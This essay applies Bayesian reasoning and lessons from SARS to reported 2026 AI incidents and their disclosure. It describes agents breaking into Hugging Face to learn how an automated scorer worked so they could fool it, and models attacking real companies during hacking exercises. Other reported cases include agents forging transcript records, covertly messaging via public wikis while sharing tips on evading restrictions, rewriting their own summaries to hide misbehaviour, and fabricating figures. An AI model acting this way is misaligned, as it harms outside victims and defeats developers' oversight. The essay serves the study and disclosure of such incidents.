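Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. The simplest version uses odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if the explanation is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a patient's symptoms suggest a 10% chance of having a disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. A test is positive for 95% of people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and negative for 99% of people who do not (its specificity). A positive result is therefore 95 times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it, so it raises the odds to 95 to 9, a probability of 91%.

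Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, meaning that it would knowingly harm outsiders to complete a task, and a 90% chance of being merely confused about where it is. It then breaks into another company's server, which a dangerous model would do in 60% of runs and a confused one in 30%. Because the break-in is twice as likely from a dangerous model, the odds that the model is dangerous rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18%. Confusion is still by far the more likely explanation, even after the attack.

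Further signs help if they are independent. Three signs, each twice as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, multiply the odds by eight and raise the probability that the model is dangerous to 47%. It would take seven such signs to give stronger evidence than the single laboratory result.

Signs from one model are rarely independent, though. A model that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation may, because of that mistake, ignore a warning, use a stolen password and publish malicious software. If the later signs always follow from the first, they add no evidence and the probability stays at 18%.

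The 60% and 30% are invented, and a developer would have trouble replacing them with real figures. A laboratory can measure the accuracy of its test on samples from people whose infection it has confirmed by other means, but nobody has one collection of models known to be dangerous and another known to be merely confused. Two honest engineers could therefore draw different conclusions from the same break-in. If one of them thought that a confused model would do this in only 10% of runs, the probability of danger would be 40%.

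Even a good test can be nearly useless for searching a large population. After finding its four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more. A test with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 4.8 million of them. Anthropic first filtered only for signs of internet access, then had Claude, its own model, review the 9.2 million transcripts that remained. This search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

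### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the investigators gave different accounts of why. Hugging Face studied the traces left on its own systems and concluded, as Lemieux and Abouzeid report, that the agent had apparently inferred that the company hosted solutions to the test and had tried to cheat. OpenAI also reported that agents in several test runs inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks.

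*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the analysis by METR and Redwood Research, found that stealing answers was probably not the main purpose. In the hacking test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a program and submit a secret string, the flag, as proof. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the flag for any of their tasks.

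However, the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag in some other way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could fool it.

The agents had broken into another company to get around a check that the scorer did not make. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid's summary of OpenAI's account, the company called the episode "a failed metagame" and said that most of the agents already held the correct flag.

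Peer influence may have mattered too. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help each other. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, though some agents refused on ethical grounds.

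These accounts overlap, since all start with agents trying to pass a test, and different agents may have had different reasons. But each account suggests a different fix. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI could hide the answers better. If they were trying to fool a scorer, OpenAI could stop setting impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be exploited in the specified way. If agents joined mostly because others asked them to, OpenAI would have to change how its models respond to requests from other agents.

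OpenAI described the attack in two ways on the same day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, while the technical report called the actions a by-product of the models' attempts to solve those tasks. Both descriptions can be right, since a model can pursue its assigned goal by means that its developer would reject. But someone who read only the first document might have a very different idea of how worrying the models were from someone who read only the second.

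The evidence about motives has weaknesses that a laboratory sample does not. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read in full, so they delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. These reading agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were analysing. The investigators did not catch the reading agents lying but could not rule it out.

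The agents under investigation had also tampered with some of the records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it ran one command when it actually ran another. All the forgeries the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but they might have missed better ones.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents within six weeks. All of them took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The same outside partner built the exercises, and a configuration error left them connected to the internet.

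| Model | What it did | How its reasoning text described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used login details leaked by one of the computers that installed it to enter a security company's database | Part of a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and took user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
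| An internal research model | Lost contact with its target when the exercise shut it down, then broke into an unrelated company's system | Part of a sealed copy of the internet, until the model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Cut off its own target by mistake, tried eight times to give up, then took over an outside organisation's machine | Part of the exercise |

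By 30 July Anthropic had found every incident except the one involving Opus 4.6. At that point it judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). Anthropic had told the models that they were offline, and in their reasoning text they mostly treated what they found as part of the exercise. The newest of the three models stopped by itself after identifying its target as real. Anthropic took this as a reason for cautious optimism but warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases.

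By 31 August, the company had partly changed its position. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents and another in a British government test to an operational security failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions.

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew the July explanation. It now judged that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence with a bias towards carrying on. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. The company had looked more closely at the reasons for the attacks, but had learned nothing new about who had attacked whom in the three incidents.

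For part of the new evidence, the researchers took the responses Mythos 5 had received during its attack and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning text had clearly identified such signs in only 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence but did not do so during the task.

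The researchers also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, adding hints that it was on the real internet. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If a false belief that the target wasn't real had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely.

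Still, the July explanation was partly right. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead by the original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package. It seems to have avoided a target it was certain was real, but to have treated any remaining doubt as permission to proceed.

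The most encouraging finding in the July report held up worst. The internal research model had stopped when it recognised a real company, but when researchers reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. It might have stopped later in the others, but Anthropic had based some of its optimism on what may have been a lucky run.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the company as real but treated attacking it as permitted. In replays from its run, adding a record of the company's registration only lowered its rate of engagement with the company's site from about 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of that engagement was just reading pages. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

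In an outbreak, doctors who find the same virus in four patients have good reason to think they are dealing with one disease. Anthropic found similar intrusions by four models, but at least two of those models responded to different corrections.

Reasoning text can make an incident harder to detect. When Anthropic tested a monitor it uses to review transcripts, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to classify the activity as harmless. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning text was removed. But removing this text would not always help. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had described the harm it was causing.

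The September assessment is still a company's investigation of its own product. AI models graded many of the results, and Anthropic could not check all of them by hand. Anthropic also has not found a single root cause for the biased reasoning. The assessment is more believable than the July one because it is less flattering, and METR has agreed to carry out an independent investigation.

### When a model suspects a test

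A model may behave differently because it is being tested, but the virus in a swab does not change because someone is testing for it, even if the patient lies to the doctor about where they have been.

A model responds to all the text it is given, and in a test this text often contains clues that it is a test, such as a company nobody has heard of or messages that sound machine-written. The model's training may have included many artificial environments, where developers rewarded some actions and penalised others. It can therefore learn to act one way where a test seems likely and another way elsewhere, without anyone intending this. This may not show in its reasoning text. In the document it published with Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model showed significant awareness of being evaluated and did not always put this into words.

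This can make a test misleading as well as imprecise. Suppose the dangerous model from the earlier example suspects a test in 80% of runs and breaks in during only 10% of those runs, but breaks in during 60% of the others. Its overall rate in tests is 20%, below the merely confused model's 30%. A break-in during a test would therefore lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 7%.

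Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse, because the model assumes that nobody real will get hurt. In Mythos 5's training, Anthropic found examples where the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was simulated. The websites were simulated, but a model that has learned to reason this way may do the same on a real one.

The same difficulty affects the figures that suggest newer models are safer. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that the model could solve only by going outside its permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was much lower for two newer models, at 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

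In every run with severe harm, the model's reasoning text treated the situation as fake in some way, which was correct because the exercise was a simulation. The newer models reached this conclusion less often, and were less likely to do harm when they did. This may be a real improvement, but the experiment cannot show how often any of these models would attack a real company, especially since the automated auditor running it was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

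How models compare also depends on the test. In another set of simulated tasks, Anthropic measured how often models tried to escape their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none, which again favours the newer model. But the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70%, although it had done severe harm in only 27% of the hacking exercises. A patient can also test positive for one disease and negative for another, but doctors know which disease each test is for.

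### Running the model again

A developer that has kept the model can run it again as often as it likes. Epidemiologists don't have this advantage, because nobody can restart the SARS outbreak from November 2002 with one doctor's travel plans changed.

Repeated runs can make weak evidence strong. In the earlier example, the model had an 18% probability of being dangerous after a single break-in. If the developer runs it 20 times and it breaks in 12 times, the probability rises to about 84%, assuming that every dangerous model breaks in 60% of the time and every confused one 30% of the time. The developer could finish these runs in an afternoon, whereas doctors may have to wait for more people to fall ill.

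The assumption matters, however. Suppose half of all confused models break in during 60% of runs and the other half never do, so that the average is still 30%. After 20 runs, the developer can be fairly sure that its own model's rate is about 60%. But dangerous models and half of the confused ones would have that rate, so the probability that its model is dangerous is still 18%. More runs would measure the rate more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether the model is dangerous or confused.

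To find out why a model acted as it did, the developer has to change something between runs, and nobody could do anything comparable with a patient's infection. Anthropic made such changes when it gave Mythos 5 hints that its target was real and told Opus 4.7 that it had no permission. It also tested whether Mythos 5 was carrying on with what it had already started. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between.

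A developer can create something like the known positive samples that a laboratory uses to check its tests. Anthropic had deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. It put this version and eight ordinary models into a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The specially trained version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and the others never did. This suggests that such training can make an attack more likely, but doesn't prove that such training caused OpenAI's incident.

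These experiments make AI evidence easier to interpret than the comparison with a single patient suggests. But an edited transcript is still artificial, which the model may notice, and the experiments require access to the model. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, so they had to work from what it had already written.

### How scientists misread SARS

An outbreak can be just as hard to interpret in its early stages. In February 2003, Chinese researchers announced that chlamydia, a type of bacteria, was the probable cause of the pneumonia in Guangdong, but doctors treating the patients had doubts. In March, laboratories in Germany and Hong Kong saw what looked like a paramyxovirus, a relative of measles and mumps. Within days, other results pointed to a new coronavirus, and on 16 April WHO announced that it caused SARS. Even then, early tests for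 the virus missed many patients in the first days of illness.

WHO issued its global alert about the new disease on 12 March, 35 days before the cause was made official. Anthropic took only slightly longer, 41 days, to get from its July explanation of the AI incidents to its September one.

The explanation of SARS remained useful for later cases. Once scientists had isolated the virus, laboratories around the world could test new patients for it, and doctors in Singapore could learn from a confirmed case in Toronto. A developer who finds out why Mythos 5 published its package learns much less about the next model, which may have been trained differently. Even among Anthropic's four incidents, knowing that Mythos 5 had talked itself into believing it was in a simulation would not have explained what Opus 4.7 did.

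SARS also shows that people can act before they know the cause. A hospital could isolate everyone who met WHO's case definition while scientists were still arguing over whether a bacterium or a virus caused the disease, because isolation stops transmission in either case. Similarly, stopping a test interrupts an agent's behavior whatever its reasons were.

### When uncertainty justifies waiting

A developer that is unsure of a model's motives should wait to learn more only if the answer could change what it should do next. Suppose pausing a test means a loss of 1 unit but would prevent a loss of 100 if the model is dangerous. Pausing is then worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1%. The developer in the earlier example puts that probability at 18% after one break-in, so it should pause, and raising the figure to 91% would not change the decision. If the available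 measure means a loss of 50 units, such as abandoning a model that took months to train, the threshold is 50% and the developer has a good reason to find out more first.

A developer may be honestly unsure why its model misbehaved and still have no excuse for letting it run. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI now requires its responders to pause any activity that they cannot clear within 30 minutes. Under this rule, the on-call staff in June would have had to stop the test unless they could show that it was safe.

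Anthropic's first response also shows that a company can stop tests and warn victims before it has a settled explanation. Anthropic began reviewing its hacking tests on 23 July and stopped all of them the same day, when it found signs of internet access. On 27 July it notified all but one of the affected organisations, which it could not reach. It published its report on 30 July, and the explanation in it turned out to be too favourable.

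The mistake still meant that for about a month, until Anthropic mentioned alignment problems on 31 August, the published account presented securing the test environment as the main remedy. Doing so would have prevented the incidents but left the models just as reckless. A developer can reduce the risk of misleading outsiders in this way by immediately reporting what happened and describing the reasons as provisional.

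Ambiguous evidence may make a developer more willing to report. In the reporting game, a more accurate test can discourage disclosure because trading partners react more harshly to a clear result. When the evidence is unclear, a developer can offer a mild explanation, and customers who cannot check it may react mildly. Disclosure then harms the developer less, but people also learn less from it about how dangerous the model is. If customers assume the worst about anything unclear, ambiguity makes the developer less willing to report.

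Whether a developer is trying to resolve its doubt helps distinguish honest doubt from an excuse. A health ministry may have to wait for samples from abroad or for new patients, but a developer can often rerun its model the same day. If it cites uncertainty for weeks and runs no experiments, it probably has little interest in the answer.

But experiments still leave some room for convenient judgements. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for one included early versions of exercises meant to teach the model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. Training for the other left out these exercises and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The version without the exercises did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more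 usable, and Anthropic chose it.

Anthropic now believes that removing the exercises was a mistake based on imperfect information. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The original doubt seems to have been honest, since Anthropic had compared versions trained with and without the exercises and found no clear difference. But a developer that always resolves such doubts in favour of the more usable product could release a series of riskier models without ever ignoring a clear warning.

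## Who outside can see an outbreak or an AI laboratory

To hide an outbreak, a government also has to hide the people who are ill, but when an AI model misbehaves in a sealed test, the only evidence is a transcript on the developer's servers, which nobody outside the company can read. The claim that the government or developer learns of the hazard first and can keep it secret therefore seems stronger for AI than for disease. The incidents of 2026 mostly support this, but they also show that AI agents can leave a lot of evidence in public places before they do serious harm.

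### How news of an outbreak gets out

Patients and their families know that something is wrong before any official does. Doctors notice when several people arrive with the same unusual symptoms. Travellers carry the disease across borders, and foreign laboratories test those who fall ill. All of these people can notice an outbreak without the government's permission, although a government can punish some of them for talking about it.

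SARS came to light in several of these ways. On 10 February 2003 ProMED, an email service on which doctors and scientists share news of outbreaks, published a question from a reader who had heard through a teachers' chat room that people were dying in Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong. China reported the outbreak to WHO the next day. At the end of February Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in Hanoi, examined the businessman who had flown in from Hong Kong, then warned of a dangerous new illness. In April a retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that hospitals in Beijing had many more SARS patients than the government admitted.

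Informal news like this often comes before official reports. Heymann and Rodier of WHO reported in 2001 that a Canadian system that scans news media for signs of disease was the first to pick up 56% of the 578 outbreaks WHO verified between July 1998 and August 2001. WHO has since said that more than 60% of first reports come from informal sources of any kind. These figures don't show how often governments hid anything, because a local newspaper may just be quicker than a ministry. They also leave out outbreaks that nobody noticed.

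An outbreak gets harder to hide as it grows. Suppose each patient has a 1% chance of leading someone outside the government's control to raise the alarm. With *n* patients, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 10% for 10 patients and 80% for 160. If 10 cases become 160 during 20 days of silence, as in the earlier example, the outbreak has only a one in five chance of staying secret that long. The alarm is likely to come late, when there are already many patients.

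Foreign laboratories can also help estimate the size of a hidden outbreak. On 17 January 2020, when China had reported 41 cases of the new coronavirus in Wuhan, researchers at Imperial College London estimated the total from three cases found in Thailand and Japan. About 3,300 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served about 19 million people. If an infected person had about ten days to travel before a doctor recognised the illness, the chance of the case turning up abroad was 3,300 × 10 ÷ 19,000,000, or about 1 in 575. Three cases abroad therefore implied about 1,700 cases in Wuhan. The estimate was rough, but it was enough to show that the reported count was far too low.

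Nobody outside a developer can do the same calculation for AI agents, because outsiders don't know how many agents were running or how likely each was to leave a trace.

### Who can see into a developer

Employees see the most. They can read transcripts while a test is still running, which makes them the closest counterpart to hospital doctors. Developers sometimes invite outside evaluators to examine a model or an incident, and some governments have their own testers. Victims see what an agent does to their systems, and anyone can search the public web for things agents have left there.

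An invited evaluator is not an outside observer, since the developer must consent and decides what to show. A government tester usually needs the developer's cooperation to examine a model before its release. Employees have access because the company gave it to them, though the company may find it hard to stop them from talking to a journalist. An agent's victims and people who search the web need no permission, but they can see only what the agent does outside the laboratory.

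Outsiders who detect an incident may also not know whose agent caused it. Hugging Face detected a break-in to its systems and announced it four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

### What researchers found on DseWiki

After the Hugging Face attack, a group of researchers called the Nightingale Collective searched the web for traces of other AI agents, without access to any developer's records. They asked an AI model what kinds of websites agents might be able to write on, then checked the candidates (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*).

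In late August the researchers came across DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents there. A moderator had deleted many of the pages, but the researchers could rebuild them from the wiki's edit history.

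The agents had used the site as a message board. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that the researchers think OpenAI had given the agents demanding research questions and allowed them to read the web but not to post on it. One set of questions was about cancer in Iowa. The agents had limited time for each task, so they left each other answers and links to sources. Some also shared advice on getting around their restrictions and avoiding notice.

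The dates below come from Willison and SiliconANGLE.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test links on another wiki |
| 24 May | Agents first write on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and begins to clean them up as spam |
| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | An agent warns others about the deletions, and agents make backup copies |
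| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's own network first browse the site |
| 22 June | The editing stops |
| 1–2 July | Agents make one last burst of edits, on a different topic |

News reports give different figures for the size of the episode. A Reuters article, published by NDTV as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, gave more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of the researchers' report, they counted about 18,000 posts on all the sites covered, under more than 3,700 names. There may have been more or fewer than 3,700 agents, since one agent could use several names and several agents could share one.

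The researchers then had to work out whose agents these were. About half of the names suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can pick that kind of name. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other companies. Much better evidence comes from the visits of 21 June, when someone on OpenAI's network in San Francisco browsed the site the way a person would. The edits stopped the next day. The most likely explanation is that employees found the message board and shut the agents down, though OpenAI might have had another reason to end the tests just then, and the burst in July shows that the problem had not ended completely.

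The moderator saw the posts nine days after the first one appeared and 39 days before the attack on Hugging Face. A doctor with a puzzling patient can send a sample to a laboratory and report the case to a health authority. The moderator was looking at a forgotten website full of statistics about Iowa, where spam was a reasonable explanation for the posts.

### What OpenAI knew about the wiki

Reuters first reported the incident on 4 September and included accounts from people familiar with the matter. Two said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Four said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted.

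OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. It also said that the activity in Germany was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that attack. Willison notes that the denial about the lawyers was narrow, since it left open whether officials had known about the wiki and said nothing.

The sources' account of "weeks" doesn't quite match the visitor logs, which record the first visit from OpenAI's network 75 days before the Reuters story. Both can be right if the employees who visited the site in June did not tell senior officials until later, much as happened with the message board in the Hugging Face case.

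The two cases may have been connected. On 27 June, six days after the first visits to DseWiki, OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents in the hacking test posting messages to each other and let the test continue. It is unclear whether anyone had told the staff about the wiki. If nobody had, a warning from colleagues might have helped more than any public announcement.

On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The company wrote that it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", to be covered in research papers and the documents it publishes with new models. It had seen the wiki as another example of behaviour it had already described there. It handled the Hugging Face attack through a different process because that was a security breach.

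The Next Web argues that OpenAI had been publishing categories of risk while withholding specific instances. OpenAI more or less conceded the point when it wrote, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, that standards were overdue for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". Specific instances matter to outsiders because a general statement that agents sometimes communicate without permission would not have led the owner of a wiki to check the site, or helped other developers work out where to look.

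OpenAI's explanation plausibly accounts for the lack of a public announcement, but not for everything the company withheld. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's statement left out what it had known and when. US congressman Pat Ryan said that he and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer. The European Commission had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when.

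Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said on 9 September that OpenAI had not been in touch. The site's operator had spent hours cleaning up after the agents. Reuters could not reach the operator, whom OpenAI may have contacted directly. If it did not, it went more than two months without sharing what it knew with someone who could have used the information, which is concealment even if nobody intended a cover-up.

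Willison finds a cover-up hard to believe because the evidence was on public websites. But nobody was reading them, and outsiders didn't recognise what the agents had written until about eight weeks after the agents stopped. A company can hide something on a public page for a while if the page is obscure enough, though it takes a large risk by doing so.

### How many more sites there were

Within hours of the Reuters story, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, had discovered further sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how he gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases. A shared description of what to look for helped here in the same way that a case definition helps doctors.

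By 9 September six sets of investigators had each found more than ten further sites. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian nonprofit, counted 18, and the Nightingale researchers had 23. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher built in 2008 and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers. One of the researchers told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*) that the agents had been active before and after the period in the original report.

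Lemieux and Abouzeid cite still earlier evidence in their survey of agent incidents. An independent laboratory had found that agents on ordinary data-retrieval tasks were probing public data providers for weaknesses as early as March.

Most of the sites found in September had only a few posts. Satter and Seetharaman describe the behaviour as in some ways closer to spam than to hacking. Volunteers could read the messages but usually could not see who ran the agents. Much of what they found has not yet been independently confirmed.

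Sydney Von Arx, one of the Nightingale researchers, said that nobody had any idea how much was out there. Epidemiologists can estimate the total number of cases, including those nobody has found. If two people search independently and find *a* and *b* cases, of which *m* are the same, the total is roughly *a* × *b* ÷ *m*. If 12 of Yoon's 18 sites were also among the 23 on the Nightingale list, the total would be about 35, of which the two searches had found 29.

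The overlap of 12 is invented, and the method would probably give too low an estimate here anyway, because the investigators were not searching independently. Many looked for strings of text that had already turned up on DseWiki, so they would tend to find the same sites and miss any where agents had written something different.

In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, expects agents to create their own communication systems increasingly often as they become more capable. If he is right, outsiders may have more to find. But more capable agents may also be more careful than those on DseWiki, which wrote in plain text and often included their maker's name in their own names.

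### What never leaves the laboratory

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with reports on six cases. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc", and it had often waited to combine several cases in one document. Under the new framework, any employee can flag misalignment for investigation and ask for public disclosure, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Senior safety and alignment staff then decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI says it may publish a report before it has solved the problem, which should shorten the delay in disclosure.

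The six cases are the best evidence of how little outsiders would otherwise see:

- An unreleased model rewrote the summaries from which it continued its work, telling itself to ignore its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 edited summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol changed similar summaries to cover up mistakes or misbehaviour.
- A model looking for earnings figures searched for access keys that other people had left exposed and used them without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up.
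- A model needed a source for an answer about the sizes of lakes, so it uploaded a file of its own and cited that.
- Models used a software repository as a message board.
- A group of agents that was supposed to use only local files shared them through a public website.

In principle, an outsider could have found a trace of the uploaded files, but not of the rewritten summaries, which appear never to have left OpenAI's systems. The summaries are also among the more worrying cases, because a model that edits its own instructions to hide cheating is undermining the company's oversight of it.

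In the calculation for outbreaks, each new patient added to the chance of an alarm. Incidents inside a sealed test have no chance of alerting an outsider, however many occur. Outsiders are therefore least likely to discover a problem while containment holds, which is also when the developer can most easily fix it.

However, agents can get out in small ways before a serious break-in. On 11 May, agents posted their first test links on DseWiki, a public wiki, two months before a different group broke into Hugging Face. The DseWiki agents did little damage, but a public discovery in early June would have been a useful warning about what OpenAI's agents could do. Outsiders could have had that warning in time if they had been looking, so what they can see does not always come too late.

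The framework could fill some of the gap, but OpenAI still chooses what to report. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI cautioned that the six cases were not a full account of the misalignment it knew about and did not show how often misalignment occurs. The upload about lakes seems to be one that The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates to October 2025, eleven months before OpenAI's report. OpenAI says it observed all six behaviours in the last six months, so it may have taken a long time to notice some of them.

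Other companies are also slow. IT Brew reports that Manifold Security found a median delay of 70 days across 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Manifold sells security for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that there is a problem, and nobody seems to have checked its count.

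A more basic problem with the 70-day median is that the ledger contains only incidents that became public. If another 59 incidents stayed secret for longer than any of these did, the true median would be at least as long as the longest delay in the ledger. Outsiders published the DseWiki incident 103 days after the agents' first post.

### A government test with a denominator

The UK AI Security Institute's tests in July are unusual because the results include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Its agents took 19 unapproved actions, spread over 10 of 122 runs (8%). If the runs were independent, the underlying rate for tests of this kind is probably between about 4% and 14%. Nobody can make such an estimate from 18,000 posts on public wikis, because they could have come from nearly all of OpenAI's agents or from a tiny fraction.

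The institute used models from two companies, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so a government can also check whether a problem is confined to one developer, without waiting for a victim to complain. But the agents in its tests had real internet access and reached real people. In one run, agents invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a piece of software to accept malicious code. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that the maintainer's refusal was the only reason no harm resulted.

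A public body that runs such a test will itself hold embarrassing information about its own agents. The institute published its results, though it had less to lose by doing so than a company with customers.

Testers also need a copy of the model. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model. A government that tests only released models would not have examined it until the danger had passed or the model had gone on sale.

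### Six days at OpenAI's offices

Evaluators working inside a company could look at unreleased models and at tests still in progress. In the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI let three researchers read the agents' logs, but only in its San Francisco offices, The Indian Express reports. It first invited them for two days from 29 July and then asked them back twice, for six days in total.

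The terms limited the investigation to about a week of agent activity and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI could also remove information from the report. Wijk and colleagues write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mention in the text. According to Redwood Research, the investigators took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment.

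Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said their view of the incident had changed substantially over the six days, and that they did not understand how the agents organised themselves until the last day. If they had left after the two days first agreed, they might have confidently reported wrong conclusions.

One excluded subject was the agents' compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks that compromise is probably more important for judging how severe the incident was, and whether OpenAI is fixing it, than the week his colleague studied.

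Evaluators also have a reason to be polite. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that OpenAI has full discretion over their access and that they want to stay on good terms with it. The investigators mention in a footnote that their work depends on strong working relationships with companies. Even so, they published an account embarrassing to OpenAI, in which hundreds of agents knowingly joined an attack. An OpenAI spokesperson said the collaboration set an important precedent.

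WHO's teams also depended on the host's permission when they waited to enter Guangdong in 2003. An evaluator based permanently at OpenAI would have avoided part of this problem. They might have seen the message board in May and the visits to DseWiki in June, and might have connected them when the on-call staff did not. The evaluator would have needed access to several teams' work, enough time to read it, and the freedom to tell someone outside.

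AI companies often object that outside access would expose their trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, answers that nuclear and aircraft companies also care about their intellectual property, but outsiders still inspect their systems.

### Employees who know

Employees can see inside an AI laboratory without an invitation, and Reuters needed people willing to talk to report what OpenAI's officials knew. Such accounts are hard to check because Reuters did not name its sources, OpenAI denied part of what they said, and readers cannot see the documents that would settle the dispute. In the wiki case, outsiders found the evidence before any employee's account reached the public.

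In an older case, a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the technical details of its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI. Although many people knew, the breach stayed secret for more than a year, according to SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, which relays a New York Times report. OpenAI's reason for not disclosing it was that the forum contained no customer data. The intruder was human, so this was not a case of misalignment, but the company faced much the same decision about whom to tell as it would in such a case.

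Leopold Aschenbrenner criticised OpenAI's security while working there. OpenAI later dismissed him, saying he had leaked internal information. He says the dismissal was political, and OpenAI says it had nothing to do with his criticism. Either way, colleagues who saw this may have become more careful about what they said.

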